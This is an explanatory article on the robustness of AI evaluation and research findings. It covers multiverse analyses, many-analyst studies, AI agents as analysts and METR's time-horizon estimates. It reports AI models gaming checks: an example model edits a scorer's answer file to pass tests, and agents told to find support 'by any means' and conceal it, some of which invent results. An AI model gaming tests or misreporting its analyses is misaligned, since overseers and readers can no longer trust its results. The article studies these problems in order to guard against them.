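# Do disputed AI results survive a different analysis? Sensitivity, review and withheld data in claims about AI capability and safety

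## What it means for a result to hold under a different analysis

Claims about what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are usually reach the public as single numbers, such as the share of problems a model solves, the length of task it can finish, or the rate at which models improve. Each number depends on analysis choices, meaning decisions about data, scoring or statistics that another competent analyst could have made differently. A result is robust if it holds under those other decisions and fragile if it does not.

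Take an invented case. A model attempts 100 coding tests, and the automatic scorer records 60 passes. Someone then reads the logs and finds that in ten of the 60 the model never did the work. It exploited a flaw in the scorer, say by editing the file that held the expected answers. If those ten runs count as passes, the model's score is 60%. If they count as failures, it is 50%. If the analyst discards them, 50 passes out of 90 remain, which is 55.6%. Nobody has miscounted. (METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has had to settle the same question about cheating runs.)

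The three figures measure different things. The 60% is the rate at which the scorer accepts the model's output, and the 50% is the rate at which the model did the intended work. The 55.6% depends on a guess that, without the exploit, the model would have solved those ten problems about as often as the other ninety. If it would have solved all ten, the figure would be 60%.

### Where the choices enter

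Besides scoring, researchers make at least six choices that can affect a result: the question, the tasks, the prompt and scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step), the exclusions, the statistical model and the wording of the claim.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmarks, examined many of these choices in its Gradient Updates newsletter. Its main example is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each. It is one of the simplest benchmarks to run, because the evaluator only has to write an instruction and set a few parameters, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Even so, four common pieces of evaluation software each run it differently.

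| Software | Instruction to the model | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | Think step by step | 0.0 for models reached over the internet |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Think step by step, then answer in a fixed format | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Give the final answer as a letter | 1.0 |
| openbench (Groq) | Answer in a fixed format | 0.5 |

The prompt and temperature made little difference on this benchmark. When Epoch AI varied them for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores fell between 74% and 80%. With only 198 questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied over a similar range when the set-up stayed the same.

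The setup matters even more when a model has to act rather than answer questions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair problems, changing only the scaffold changed the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. The right scaffold depends on the question. A comparison of two models should use the same standard scaffold for both, but a test of the most that current systems can do has to use the best product available for each model.

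Test problems are often excluded for practical reasons. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure difficulties. The missing 23 are 4.6% of the set, so a score of 70% on the 477 could mean anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500. Evaluators also have to decide how to score a question when the company hosting the model returns an error or cuts the answer short. When Epoch AI compared hosts, it retried each question up to three times and then scored any remaining error as a wrong answer. For its own published results, it normally reruns the test until the errors are gone. Both rules are reasonable, because counting errors measures the service a user gets and rerunning the test measures the model itself.

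An average score needs very little statistical modeling, while fitting a trend line or converting passes and failures into a length of task needs much more. The wording of the claim comes last. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) discusses a psychology paper that reported an effect of men's "upper-body strength" on their politics. The paper's measure of strength was arm circumference, and two of its three samples were college students. Recalculating the results would not reveal this problem, because the numbers are fine but the claim is broader than they support.

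Some of these decisions have a better answer, which evaluators can look for without first checking which model it favours. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared eight set-up decisions for base language models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They preferred set-ups whose scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above random guessing and produced stable rankings. Using several prompts helped consistently, but the best way to pose the task depended on model size.

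### What confidence intervals and p-values leave out

An analyst who reports 60 passes in 100 would normally add a confidence interval, a range that shows how much the result could be off because of chance in the sample. The standard error of a proportion p from n tests is √(p(1−p)/n), which here is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 50% to 70%. The 95% means that if the sampling were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true pass rate.

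If the experiment were a hundred times larger, with 10,000 tests, 6,000 recorded passes and 1,000 exploits, the interval would shrink to 59–61%. The two ways of scoring the exploits would still differ by ten points, because the disagreement is about what to count, which more data cannot settle. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe the formula behind this interval as at best a lower bound on error, since it ignores mismeasurement, misclassification and much else, though they still think it a useful baseline.

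A p-value also doesn't reflect uncertainty about which analysis is right. It is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result "statistically significant" when it falls below 0.05. To test whether the model's pass rate exceeds 50%, we calculate how often a model with a true rate of exactly 50% would do at least as well. It would pass 60 or more times in 100 about 3% of the time, so 60 passes looks like good evidence of a higher rate. But counting the exploits as failures raises that probability to 54%, and discarding them raises it to 17%.

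Gelman and Loken found a subtler difficulty. A p-value depends on data that never occurred, so it also depends on what the analyst would have done with those other data. They distinguish four procedures:

1. The analyst has only one possible test and runs it.
2. The analyst picks one test from many before seeing the data.
3. The analyst runs one test, but would have run a different one had the data looked different.
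4. The analyst runs many tests and reports the best.

Researchers accused of running many tests and reporting the best one protest that they ran a single analysis, and usually they are telling the truth. Gelman and Loken think most of them let the data influence which test they ran. Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better at arithmetic when the problems concern health care or the military. A pattern only among men would fit the theory, since men may be more ideological, but so would a pattern only among women, since women may be more sensitive to context. Each test is reasonable and each researcher runs only one, but the p-value is still too small because its calculation assumes the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data showed. Gelman and Loken called this the garden of forking paths.

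### Running the alternatives

A sensitivity analysis recomputes a result under changed assumptions, often one at a time, to see how far it moves. A multiverse analysis runs all the combinations of defensible choices, or a large sample of them, and reports the full spread of results. Running combinations matters because two choices that make little difference separately can change the conclusion when combined. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) introduces the method with an example in which three ways of measuring something, two of cleaning the data, three statistical models and two methods of fitting them make 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 analyses.

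Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the name "multiverse" in *Increasing Transparency*. They reanalysed a 2013 study by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius that reported that fertility has opposite effects on religiosity in single women and women in relationships. The published p-value in the first of its two experiments was 0.012. Preparing the data required five decisions, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether to drop women with irregular cycles. Steegen et al. took alternatives from the same researchers' other papers where they could and removed combinations that contradicted each other. This left 120 versions of the dataset, of which seven gave a significant result.

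The result was less stark in the second experiment, where the effect on religiosity was significant in 88 of 210 versions. More usefully, the exercise showed that the result for attitudes to social issues depended largely on how women who described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner" were classed. The effect was significant in most versions when they were classed as single, as in the original paper, but vanished when they were classed as being in a relationship. The problem was an ambiguous questionnaire item, and a clearer one would have cut the 120 versions to 40. The exercise was possible only because Durante shared the raw data.

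Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed a related method in *Specification Curve*, building on economists' older habit of showing results under several models. A specification curve ranks the results from lowest to highest and marks beneath each one the choices that produced it, so readers can see which choices go with the most extreme results. Their test case was a paper claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They identified 1,728 reasonable specifications, whose estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. Most estimates were in the direction the paper had predicted, but by their count only 37 supported the finding at the usual standard of significance. They also proposed testing the whole curve at once by shuffling the names among the hurricanes many times, rerunning every specification on each shuffled dataset, and counting how often chance alone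 produces a curve as striking as the real one.

Researchers have since applied these methods to AI evaluation. For instance, *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) varies the AI judge that marks answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark. Another way to explore alternative analyses is to give one dataset to many independent teams and let each choose how to analyse it.

### The padded multiverse

The value of a multiverse depends on the quality of its analyses, and Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) point out in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that bad analyses can quickly outnumber good ones. Suppose an analyst treats five two-way decisions as arbitrary when one option is plainly better in each case. The multiverse then holds 2⁵ = 32 analyses, and only one of them (3%) uses the better option every time. With three options per decision, the share falls to 0.4%. The median of such a multiverse is almost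 uninformative, and a sound result can look fragile because most of the analyses it is compared with are poor.

Critics argue that this happened in 2019, when Orben and Przybylski ran a very large specification curve on adolescents' well-being and use of digital technology and concluded that any link was small. For some measures of well-being, they used every possible combination of items from longer questionnaires. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that one full 25-item scale has a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that 80% of its variation is signal, while a single item from it has a reliability of about 0.14. Noisy measures hide real associations, and the analysis included more than 15,000 of these shortened measures. Twenge and colleagues later built their own specification curve from the same datasets and, as Rohrer and colleagues recount, found a substantial negative association between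 social media use and well-being among girls, which left the dispute unresolved.

Padding can also make a weak result look robust. Short and colleagues warn that analyses which share most of their steps can produce nearly identical datasets, so their agreement is closer to repetition than to robustness. The frequency of a result in a multiverse is also not the probability that it is true. Seven significant versions out of 120 do not mean a 6% chance that the effect is real, because nobody drew the 120 at random from a population of correct analyses.

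Short and colleagues suggest two filters. Each analysis must first be defensible on its own, as if it were the only one in the paper. The analyst can then ask whether the remaining analyses are equivalent, meaning that they measure the same thing about equally well. These filters help, but they leave room for dispute, since a researcher can declare inconvenient analyses "non-equivalent". Jessica Hullman, in *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, a blog post of February 2026, sees no reason why people should agree on which analyses belong in a multiverse more easily than they agree on a single analysis. She adds that AI agents can now construct a multiverse from a published paper with very little effort. If so, a large number of analyses should not impress readers by itself. It is more useful to know which choice changes the result and whether that choice has a right answer.

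### Size, direction and decision

Under a different analysis, a claim can hold in one respect and fail in another. Suppose the model in the opening example replaces an older one that passed 40 of the same 100 tests without using any exploits. The size of the improvement is ten points or twenty, depending on the scoring, but the newer model scores higher under all three rules.

Whether a decision holds depends on its threshold. The dispute over the ten runs doesn't matter to a company that will deploy the model at a pass rate of 45%, but it determines the decision if the company requires 55%. The burden of proof also matters. A developer who has to rule out a danger needs every defensible analysis to fall below the threshold, so one credible analysis above it is reason enough to keep the safeguards on. Someone claiming a breakthrough ought to need every defensible analysis to fall above it,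 so the same range of results can justify keeping the safeguards on without justifying the claim.

The hurricane paper's result held in a weaker sense, in that most estimates had the same sign. But the estimates ranged from slightly negative to twelve extra deaths, and few specifications gave an effect distinguishable from zero, so an emergency planner could do very little with the result.

### Choice, error or distortion

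A number can change under reanalysis for three reasons. The original analyst and the critic may have made different, defensible choices. The analyst may have made an error, which is wrong whatever result it gives. Or there may have been distortion, in which someone chose, hid or worded an analysis because of its result. Epoch AI found a clear example of an error. One host of a gpt-oss model was not receiving the setting for how long the model should reason, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same performance.

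Distortion is harder to establish because it concerns motive. *People are missing the point on Wansink* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog about the food researcher Brian Wansink, argues that a fixation on cheating is harmful because it makes honest researchers with flawed methods feel accused and leads others to conclude that their methods must be fine because they don't cheat. Five questions help to separate the cases without guessing at motives.

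A different number is evidence against a result only if both analyses address the same question. In the opening example, 60% is the correct answer to a question about the scorer, and 50% is the correct answer to a question about the work. It would be a mistake to present the 60% as the answer to the question about the work.

Preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the result, protects well against distortion but not against fragility. As Steegen et al. note, a preregistered analysis is still one of many possible analyses, and its choices can be arbitrary even though they were made in advance.

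Whether the analyst disclosed the choice matters. Readers who know that OpenAI ran 477 problems can work out the bounds in a minute, but otherwise they have no reason to try. Disclosing a bad choice doesn't make it a good one, but hiding a choice that affects the result is a warning sign even if the choice was reasonable.

If all the choices in an analysis help its claim, and no stated policy accounts for this, the pattern needs an explanation. Five independent two-way choices, each as likely to help the claim as to hurt it, would all help it one time in 32. Real choices are seldom independent, and a policy such as "always take the more cautious option" will push them in one direction for an innocent reason.

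Nobody can observe directly whether an analyst would have accepted a choice had the result been unwelcome, but similar cases treated differently come close to showing it. In the paper on arm circumference, the effect among American subjects was not significant on the full scale for attitudes to redistribution. It became significant when the researchers dropped two items that were unreliable in that sample. The scale was also unreliable in the Argentine sample, but there they kept it and remarked that their result had appeared in spite of the noise. They disclosed all of this, and Gelman and Loken allow that each decision may make perfect sense. It is still hard to believe that the researchers would have dropped the two items if the American result had been significant with them included.

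## How far analysts differ on the same data

In a many-analyst study, independent teams work from the same data, so differences in their answers come from their analysis choices and any mistakes they make, not from luck in the sample.

In the best-known example, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not. Their estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93).

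Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses about brain activity. No two teams used the same workflow, and an average of about a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority on each hypothesis.

In finance, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) gave 164 teams a record of 720 million trades in futures on a European share index and asked whether six features of the market had changed over time. *Nonstandard Errors* reported that the variation in estimates between teams was about as large as the teams' own standard errors, which measure sampling error. *AI "Errors"* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) gives the spread for each question. Clients' share of trading was easy to measure because the data marked client trades, and the middle half of teams put its trend between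 −3.5% and −2.4% a year. Market efficiency has no single agreed measure, and the middle half of estimates for its trend ran from −6.2% to +0.5%, with extremes of −171% and +74,491%.

The organisers of such studies may pick questions that leave unusual room for disagreement. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, addressed this by taking one claim from each of 100 papers in a stratified random sample from 2009 to 2018. At least five analysts reanalysed each claim, producing 504 reanalyses. Of these, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2% found the opposite effect. The reanalyses matched the original less often on the size of the effect. Only 34% of the new estimates fell within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group means divided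 by the standard deviation within the groups, and 57% fell within 0.20.

All the reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion on 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half agreed on 80. The rate of unanimous agreement depends on how many people reanalyse each claim. If each reanalysis had an independent 74% chance of agreeing, five would all agree only 22% of the time. The actual rate of 34% is higher, which suggests that some claims are much more likely than others to be confirmed by reanalysis. Reanalysts agreed more often with claims from experiments than with claims from observational data, probably because experiments leave analysts fewer decisions to make.

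Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since analysts who rated themselves as more expert departed from the original result about as often as the others. The new effects tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 against 0.43 in the original papers. Either the original researchers leaned towards large effects or the reanalysts leaned towards small ones. The study's design could also have both raised and lowered agreement. Aczel and colleagues dropped papers whose numbers they could not reproduce and let the analysts read the original paper, both of which favour agreement, but some analysts may have wanted to find something new, which would reduce it.

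### AI agents as the analysts

Many-analyst studies with human teams are rare because they take so much work. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) used AI agents instead, which made it possible to change one feature of the analyst and hold everything else fixed.

The AI agents analysed three datasets: the red-card data, METR's randomised trial of AI help for programmers, and American election surveys on television news and political views. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, so agents could not disagree merely because they had answered different questions. The agent then cleaned the data, chose control variables and a statistical model, ran its own code and reported in writing whether the data supported the hypothesis. Four language models did this under five personas, for 4,946 runs in total.

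The personas differed only in their instructions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as true. The fourth instructed the agent to search exhaustively for supportive specifications and present the strongest defensible one as its main result. The fifth added that the agent must do this by any means and not mention the instruction in its report.

A separate AI auditor then read the full transcript of each run, including the code and its output. It scored the work on 13 points, such as whether the agent had estimated the right quantity and whether the conclusion followed from the result. A filter was needed because in early tests a few agents had invented results and others had recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. The auditor passed 3,303 runs, or 67%. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs under each of the first three personas,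 but 53% and 57% under the two that sought confirmation.

Results still differed among the runs that passed. On the election data, their estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as the number of control variables and whether to pool survey years. The share of runs that found support for the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical persona and the most confirmation-seeking one by 34 percentage points on the election data and 66 on the programming trial. Bertran and colleagues do not state whether those two figures include rejected runs, but they report that the filter narrowed the gap without closing it. Changing the model also changed the conclusions, especially on the red-card and programming data.

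Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect, while asking it to support the hypothesis produced the large shifts. The modest effect matches the human studies, in which analysts' prior beliefs had little association with their results.

The filter would probably work less well in practice, for two reasons. The auditor saw every step the agent took, while a journal reviewer usually sees only the finished report. The auditor was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four analysts and the one with the lowest rejection rate, at 18%. Its analyses may have been better, or the auditor may have accepted analyses like its own more readily.

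### When AI analysts agree

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, ran a pilot modelled on the finance study but using American data. They had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about 2015–2024 trading in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

Often one decision accounted for most of the disagreement. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variation between agents. The agents had answered different questions, and both answers can be right, because share prices can rise while fewer shares change hands. The choice of measure also depended on the model. On market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet used one family of measures, and all of those running Claude Opus used another.

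Each agent then received written reviews from two AI reviewers. In response, 42% of the agents changed a measure, but the spread of estimates barely changed. Next the agents read the five top-rated reports, and the spread within the measures they converged on fell by 80–99%. Much of this was imitation. On trading volume, 87% of the agents who had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those who had used shares switched to dollars. If they had worked out which measure was better, most of the switching should have been in the same direction.

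Huang and colleagues compared AI and human analysts on the European futures data. They gave GPT-5.2 the same instructions as the 164 human teams and ran it 158 times. The model never saw the trades, which are confidential. It wrote code from a description of the dataset, and the researchers ran that code on their own computers.

The middle half of the AI estimates spanned a narrower range than the middle half of the human estimates on three of the six hypotheses. Huang and colleagues then matched each human and AI analysis to the nearest path through a standard set of choices and compared the estimates those paths give. On this measure, the AI estimates were less spread out on all six hypotheses, but for market efficiency the AI median was +3.5% a year and the human median was −4.8%. The matching is imperfect because the human paths come from the teams' survey answers and the AI paths come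 from a model's reading of the code.

The AI runs agreed with one another because they kept making the same choices. They rarely removed outliers or the opening and closing minutes of trading, and almost never worked with daily data, as many human teams did. Huang and colleagues call such departures "AI errors" but acknowledge that the AI choice may sometimes be better. Because all 158 runs came from one model, they are far from independent, and their agreement is weak evidence that a result is robust.

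### A rubric for valid alternatives

Drawing on the pilot, Gao and Xiao built a system that lists the possible choices once instead of waiting for many agents to rediscover them. One agent reproduces a published result and another lists alternatives to each decision behind it. A third then applies a rubric with three conditions, taken from Simonsohn and colleagues' work on specification curves:

1. The alternative must measure the same thing as the original claim.
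2. Its statistics must suit the design of the study.
3. It must not duplicate another alternative under a different name.

The third agent rates each option valid, questionable or invalid and chooses the significance test before anyone has seen an estimate. Other agents run the remaining combinations and check the code. For ten papers from one management journal, the system listed 1,857 options and rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. It kept the questionable options but flagged them. The table shows the results for the published conclusions across the resulting 1,755 specifications. Gao and Xiao do not name the papers.

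| Paper | Specifications | Same direction as published | Same direction and significant | Main finding of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | Effect about half the published size |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | A second research design gives firmer support |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | Original understated its uncertainty |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% | Result holds |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% | Data cover only a selected group |
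| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | Effect comes from a faulty comparison group |
| F, main analysis | 96 | 100% | 67% | Result holds |
| F, second analysis | 74 | 68% | 20% | Weaker support |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | Data cleaning moves p just above 0.05 |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | Depends on the significance test |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | Groups were already diverging |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | "Effect" appears before the treatment |

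Reanalysis usually preserved the direction of an effect but often not its statistical significance. Paper C shows why. Its treatment applied to whole areas, while its data covered smaller units within them. Units in the same area share the treatment and much else, so they can't be counted as independent tests. When the system calculated the uncertainty at the level of areas, the p-value of the paper's own specification rose from below 0.001 to 0.150, although the typical estimate was slightly larger than the published one. The rubric rated the original method invalid, so this was an error, at least by current standards, rather than a disagreement between defensible choices.

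A high survival rate can also mislead. Paper J's conclusion survived in 91 specifications, but 90 of them also showed an "effect" on outcomes measured before the treatment, so something else was probably producing the result. Low rates need similar care, because a small study with a p-value of 0.04 can lose significance after a trivial change even if the effect is real.

Five of the ten papers made an explicit claim about robustness or a diagnostic check that their own data contradicted. One said that calculating uncertainty at the level of treatment made no difference, but every headline result lost significance when the system calculated it that way. The ten papers were not a random sample, so these counts don't show how common such problems are.

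The rubric also leaves more to judgment than its three conditions suggest, so a survival rate depends on which model does the checking. When Gao and Xiao had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeat the whole procedure, it agreed with 66% of the ratings on matched options and reached the same overall verdict on six papers. For paper H, it chose a different significance test, and the survival rate rose from 0% to 38%. For paper I, it did not propose adjusting for the groups' earlier trends, and the rate rose from 10% to 46%.

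### One model, 28 fairness scores

Machine-learning systems have the same problem. In 2024, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, in *One Model Many Scores*, ran a multiverse analysis of a system that predicts whether Americans on low incomes have public health insurance. They measured its fairness to racial groups with the equalised odds difference. This score is the larger of two gaps between groups, the gap in the share of insured people correctly identified and the gap in the share of uninsured people wrongly labelled as insured. If the first gap is 20 points, say 80% for one group and 60% for another, and the second is ten points, the score is 0.20. A score of 0 is perfectly fair and 1 is the worst possible.

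They first varied nine decisions about building the model, such as which groups to drop from the training data and where to set the cutoff for a positive prediction. This gave 61,440 versions, whose scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Accuracy had little to do with fairness, so a developer could often choose a fairer version without losing performance. The most influential decision was whether to balance the training and test sets by race, insurance status, both or neither. Developers might easily overlook this decision, but it accounted for 37.5% of the variation in the score.

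They then ran 28 evaluations of each finished model without changing the model itself, covering every combination of two ways of grouping people by race, two rules on excluding small groups and seven choices of test population. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9.

One model scored 0.64 when the analysis used all the test data and compared every racial group with every other. The score fell to 0.02 when the analysis merged all the minority groups into one and compared it with the white majority. Neither the model nor its predictions had changed. Merging the groups lets good results for one minority cancel out poor results for another.

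Simson and colleagues call the deliberate use of this freedom "fairness hacking". Their range overstates the disagreement between defensible evaluations, because it includes practices they strongly discourage, such as leaving small groups out of the test. Comparing all pairs also has a weakness, because a gap involving very few people can determine the whole score. But the range is a fair measure of how much better an evaluator can make a model look if nobody asks about the method. They recommend publishing all the scores, which takes little extra work because the model needs no retraining.

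### Cheap checks and cheap searching

The human finance study took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work. Gao and Xiao's pilot cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, and their check of a published paper cost a median of $56. At that price, authors could test their own work before submission, and journals could check the most important papers. These checks could also strengthen the case for sound results. The finding that all 216 specifications point the same way supports paper A much more strongly than the handful of robustness tests in a typical article would.

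Seeing alternative analyses also seems to help readers. In *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), 48 people gave their beliefs about a question before and after seeing AI-generated analyses. Those who saw a single extreme analysis moved too far towards it. Those who also saw other defensible analyses relied on it less and ended closer to the middle of the results. Participants rarely thought of alternatives on their own, so telling them to be sceptical might not have worked.

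The same low price helps anyone who wants a particular answer. If only 10% of defensible analyses support a claim, as with paper I, someone who draws 20 at random has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one that does. At $3.17 each, the median cost per agent in the first stage of Gao and Xiao's pilot, the search would cost about $63. Asking the agents to support the claim, as Bertran and colleagues' last two personas did, could shorten the search. The published analysis might itself be sound, so a reviewer who looked only for mistakes would find none.

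Bertran and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis should also publish a multiverse or specification curve and the exact prompts, treating the prompts as seriously as code and data. This would reveal whether a prompt asked the AI to find support for a hypothesis, but it would not reveal that someone ran a neutral prompt 50 times and kept the best result, unless they also had to report the number of runs and the result of each.

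Gao and Xiao suggest that authors list the important alternatives they considered but did not use, and explain why. They also want authors to be able to inspect and answer an AI assessment before anyone publishes it. That seems wise, given how much the verdicts on papers H and I depended on the model. All these proposals rely on people reporting their own searches honestly. An outsider with the data can at least rerun the analysis and see whether the published result is typical.

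## How long a task AI can complete: METR's time-horizon estimates

In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. This means METR expects the model to succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. The figure measures the person's time, and AI agents usually finish much faster.

The estimate was about twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) thinks the estimate did a lot to create the impression that progress was speeding up. So it matters how much the number depends on METR's analysis choices. In March 2026, METR published Alexander Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which examines this in detail and is probably the fullest sensitivity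 analysis of any AI capability number.

### From passes and failures to hours

METR's suite at the time had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt it, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For tasks that nobody attempted or completed, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help.

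Each model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve gives this probability of success:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fitting procedure picks the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The 50% horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope, β, determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

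The 80% horizon comes from the same two numbers, h and β. Setting p to 0.8 makes (t/h)^β equal to 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h = 12 hours, the 80% horizon is three hours if β = 1, and 1 hour 11 minutes if β = 0.6, which is close to the slope for Opus 4.6.

Many of the tasks belong to families of similar tasks. To keep large families from dominating the result, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap. It repeatedly draws random samples of families, tasks and attempts from its data, refits the curve to each sample and records how much the horizon varies.

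METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally because the test suite has few very long tasks, and the human times for those tasks are more often guesses than measurements (Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

### An error in the fit

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software chose h and β by how well they fitted the data, minus a penalty that grew with the square of β. Statisticians use such penalties, known as regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise. Here the penalty pulled every slope towards zero, making every curve slightly too shallow. This lowered the 50% horizons of weak models, raised those of strong ones and generally lowered the 80% horizons.

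Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, so the original can't have been much above 15 hours.

This was an error rather than a disputed choice, because nobody had a reason to expect slopes near zero. It also doesn't look like deliberate distortion, because the penalty made the newest models look better at 50% success but worse at 80%, and METR announced the mistake itself.

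### Why failures on easy tasks raise the estimate

The logistic curve is also overly sensitive to the trivial tasks that models occasionally fail. Suppose two curves have a 12-hour horizon, one with a slope of 1 and one with a slope of 0.6. On a one-minute task, the steep curve gives a 1 in 721 probability of failure, and the shallow curve gives about 1 in 53. Each such failure therefore counts heavily against the steep curve, so the fitting procedure settles on a shallow one.

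Suppose a model passes 70% of four-hour tasks. A curve through that point with a slope of 1 falls to 50% at 9 hours 20 minutes, while a shallower curve with a slope of 0.6 falls to 50% at about 16 hours 25 minutes. The shallower curve also shortens the 80% horizon, from 2 hours 20 minutes to 1 hour 38 minutes. Results on much longer tasks could show which curve is right, but the suite has no task longer than 30 hours.

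Barry tested this by altering the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The change only improved the model's results, but it lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, while nearly doubling the 80% horizon to more than two hours. A measure of ability shouldn't fall when performance improves, so this is a defect in the method, though the effect on the 50% horizon was large only for Opus 4.6.

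Barry tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length. One multiplied the logistic curve by 0.995, which assumes that a model fails about one in 200 of even the easiest tasks. Others used curves that treat failures on easy tasks as more likely, or a fitting rule that gives those failures less weight. Four used no formula and smoothed the observed success rates directly. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

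### Which curve predicts best

Cross-validation can be used to choose between curves without looking at the horizons they produce. Barry hid one family of tasks, fitted each curve to a model's results on the rest, and compared the curve's predictions for the hidden family with the model's actual results. He repeated this for every family and every model.

A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models gave the best predictions. Barry had wondered whether it was better to pull the slopes towards their average than towards zero. The harder he pulled them towards the average, the better the predictions became, so he ended up making the slopes identical. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

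Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), later confirmed this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They scored both versions on 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and the version with the shared slope did better on 11. Barry's results imply that this version gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

That is a good argument for the lower figure, but not a conclusive one. Cross-validation mostly measures how well a curve predicts at lengths where there are many tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and those 31 determine where a very strong model's curve crosses 50%.

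The choice of curve has mattered less in other data. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both a METR-style logistic curve and a simple exponential decay to models' results on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

### Public tasks and uncertain human times

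About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Excluding them usually changes the 50% horizon by 5–10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, five machine-learning research tasks that require the model to optimise something. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of these tasks and from 25% to 100% on another. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation problems. Barry suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate, and that seems right. It is hard to call the private-only figure more correct, since it excludes legitimate successes, but an analyst worried about leaked tasks could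 have chosen it in advance.

The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of METR's guesses fall within a factor of four. These errors don't simply cancel out, because the tasks with the longest estimated times rank that high partly because someone overestimated them, so a model that passes them gets too much credit.

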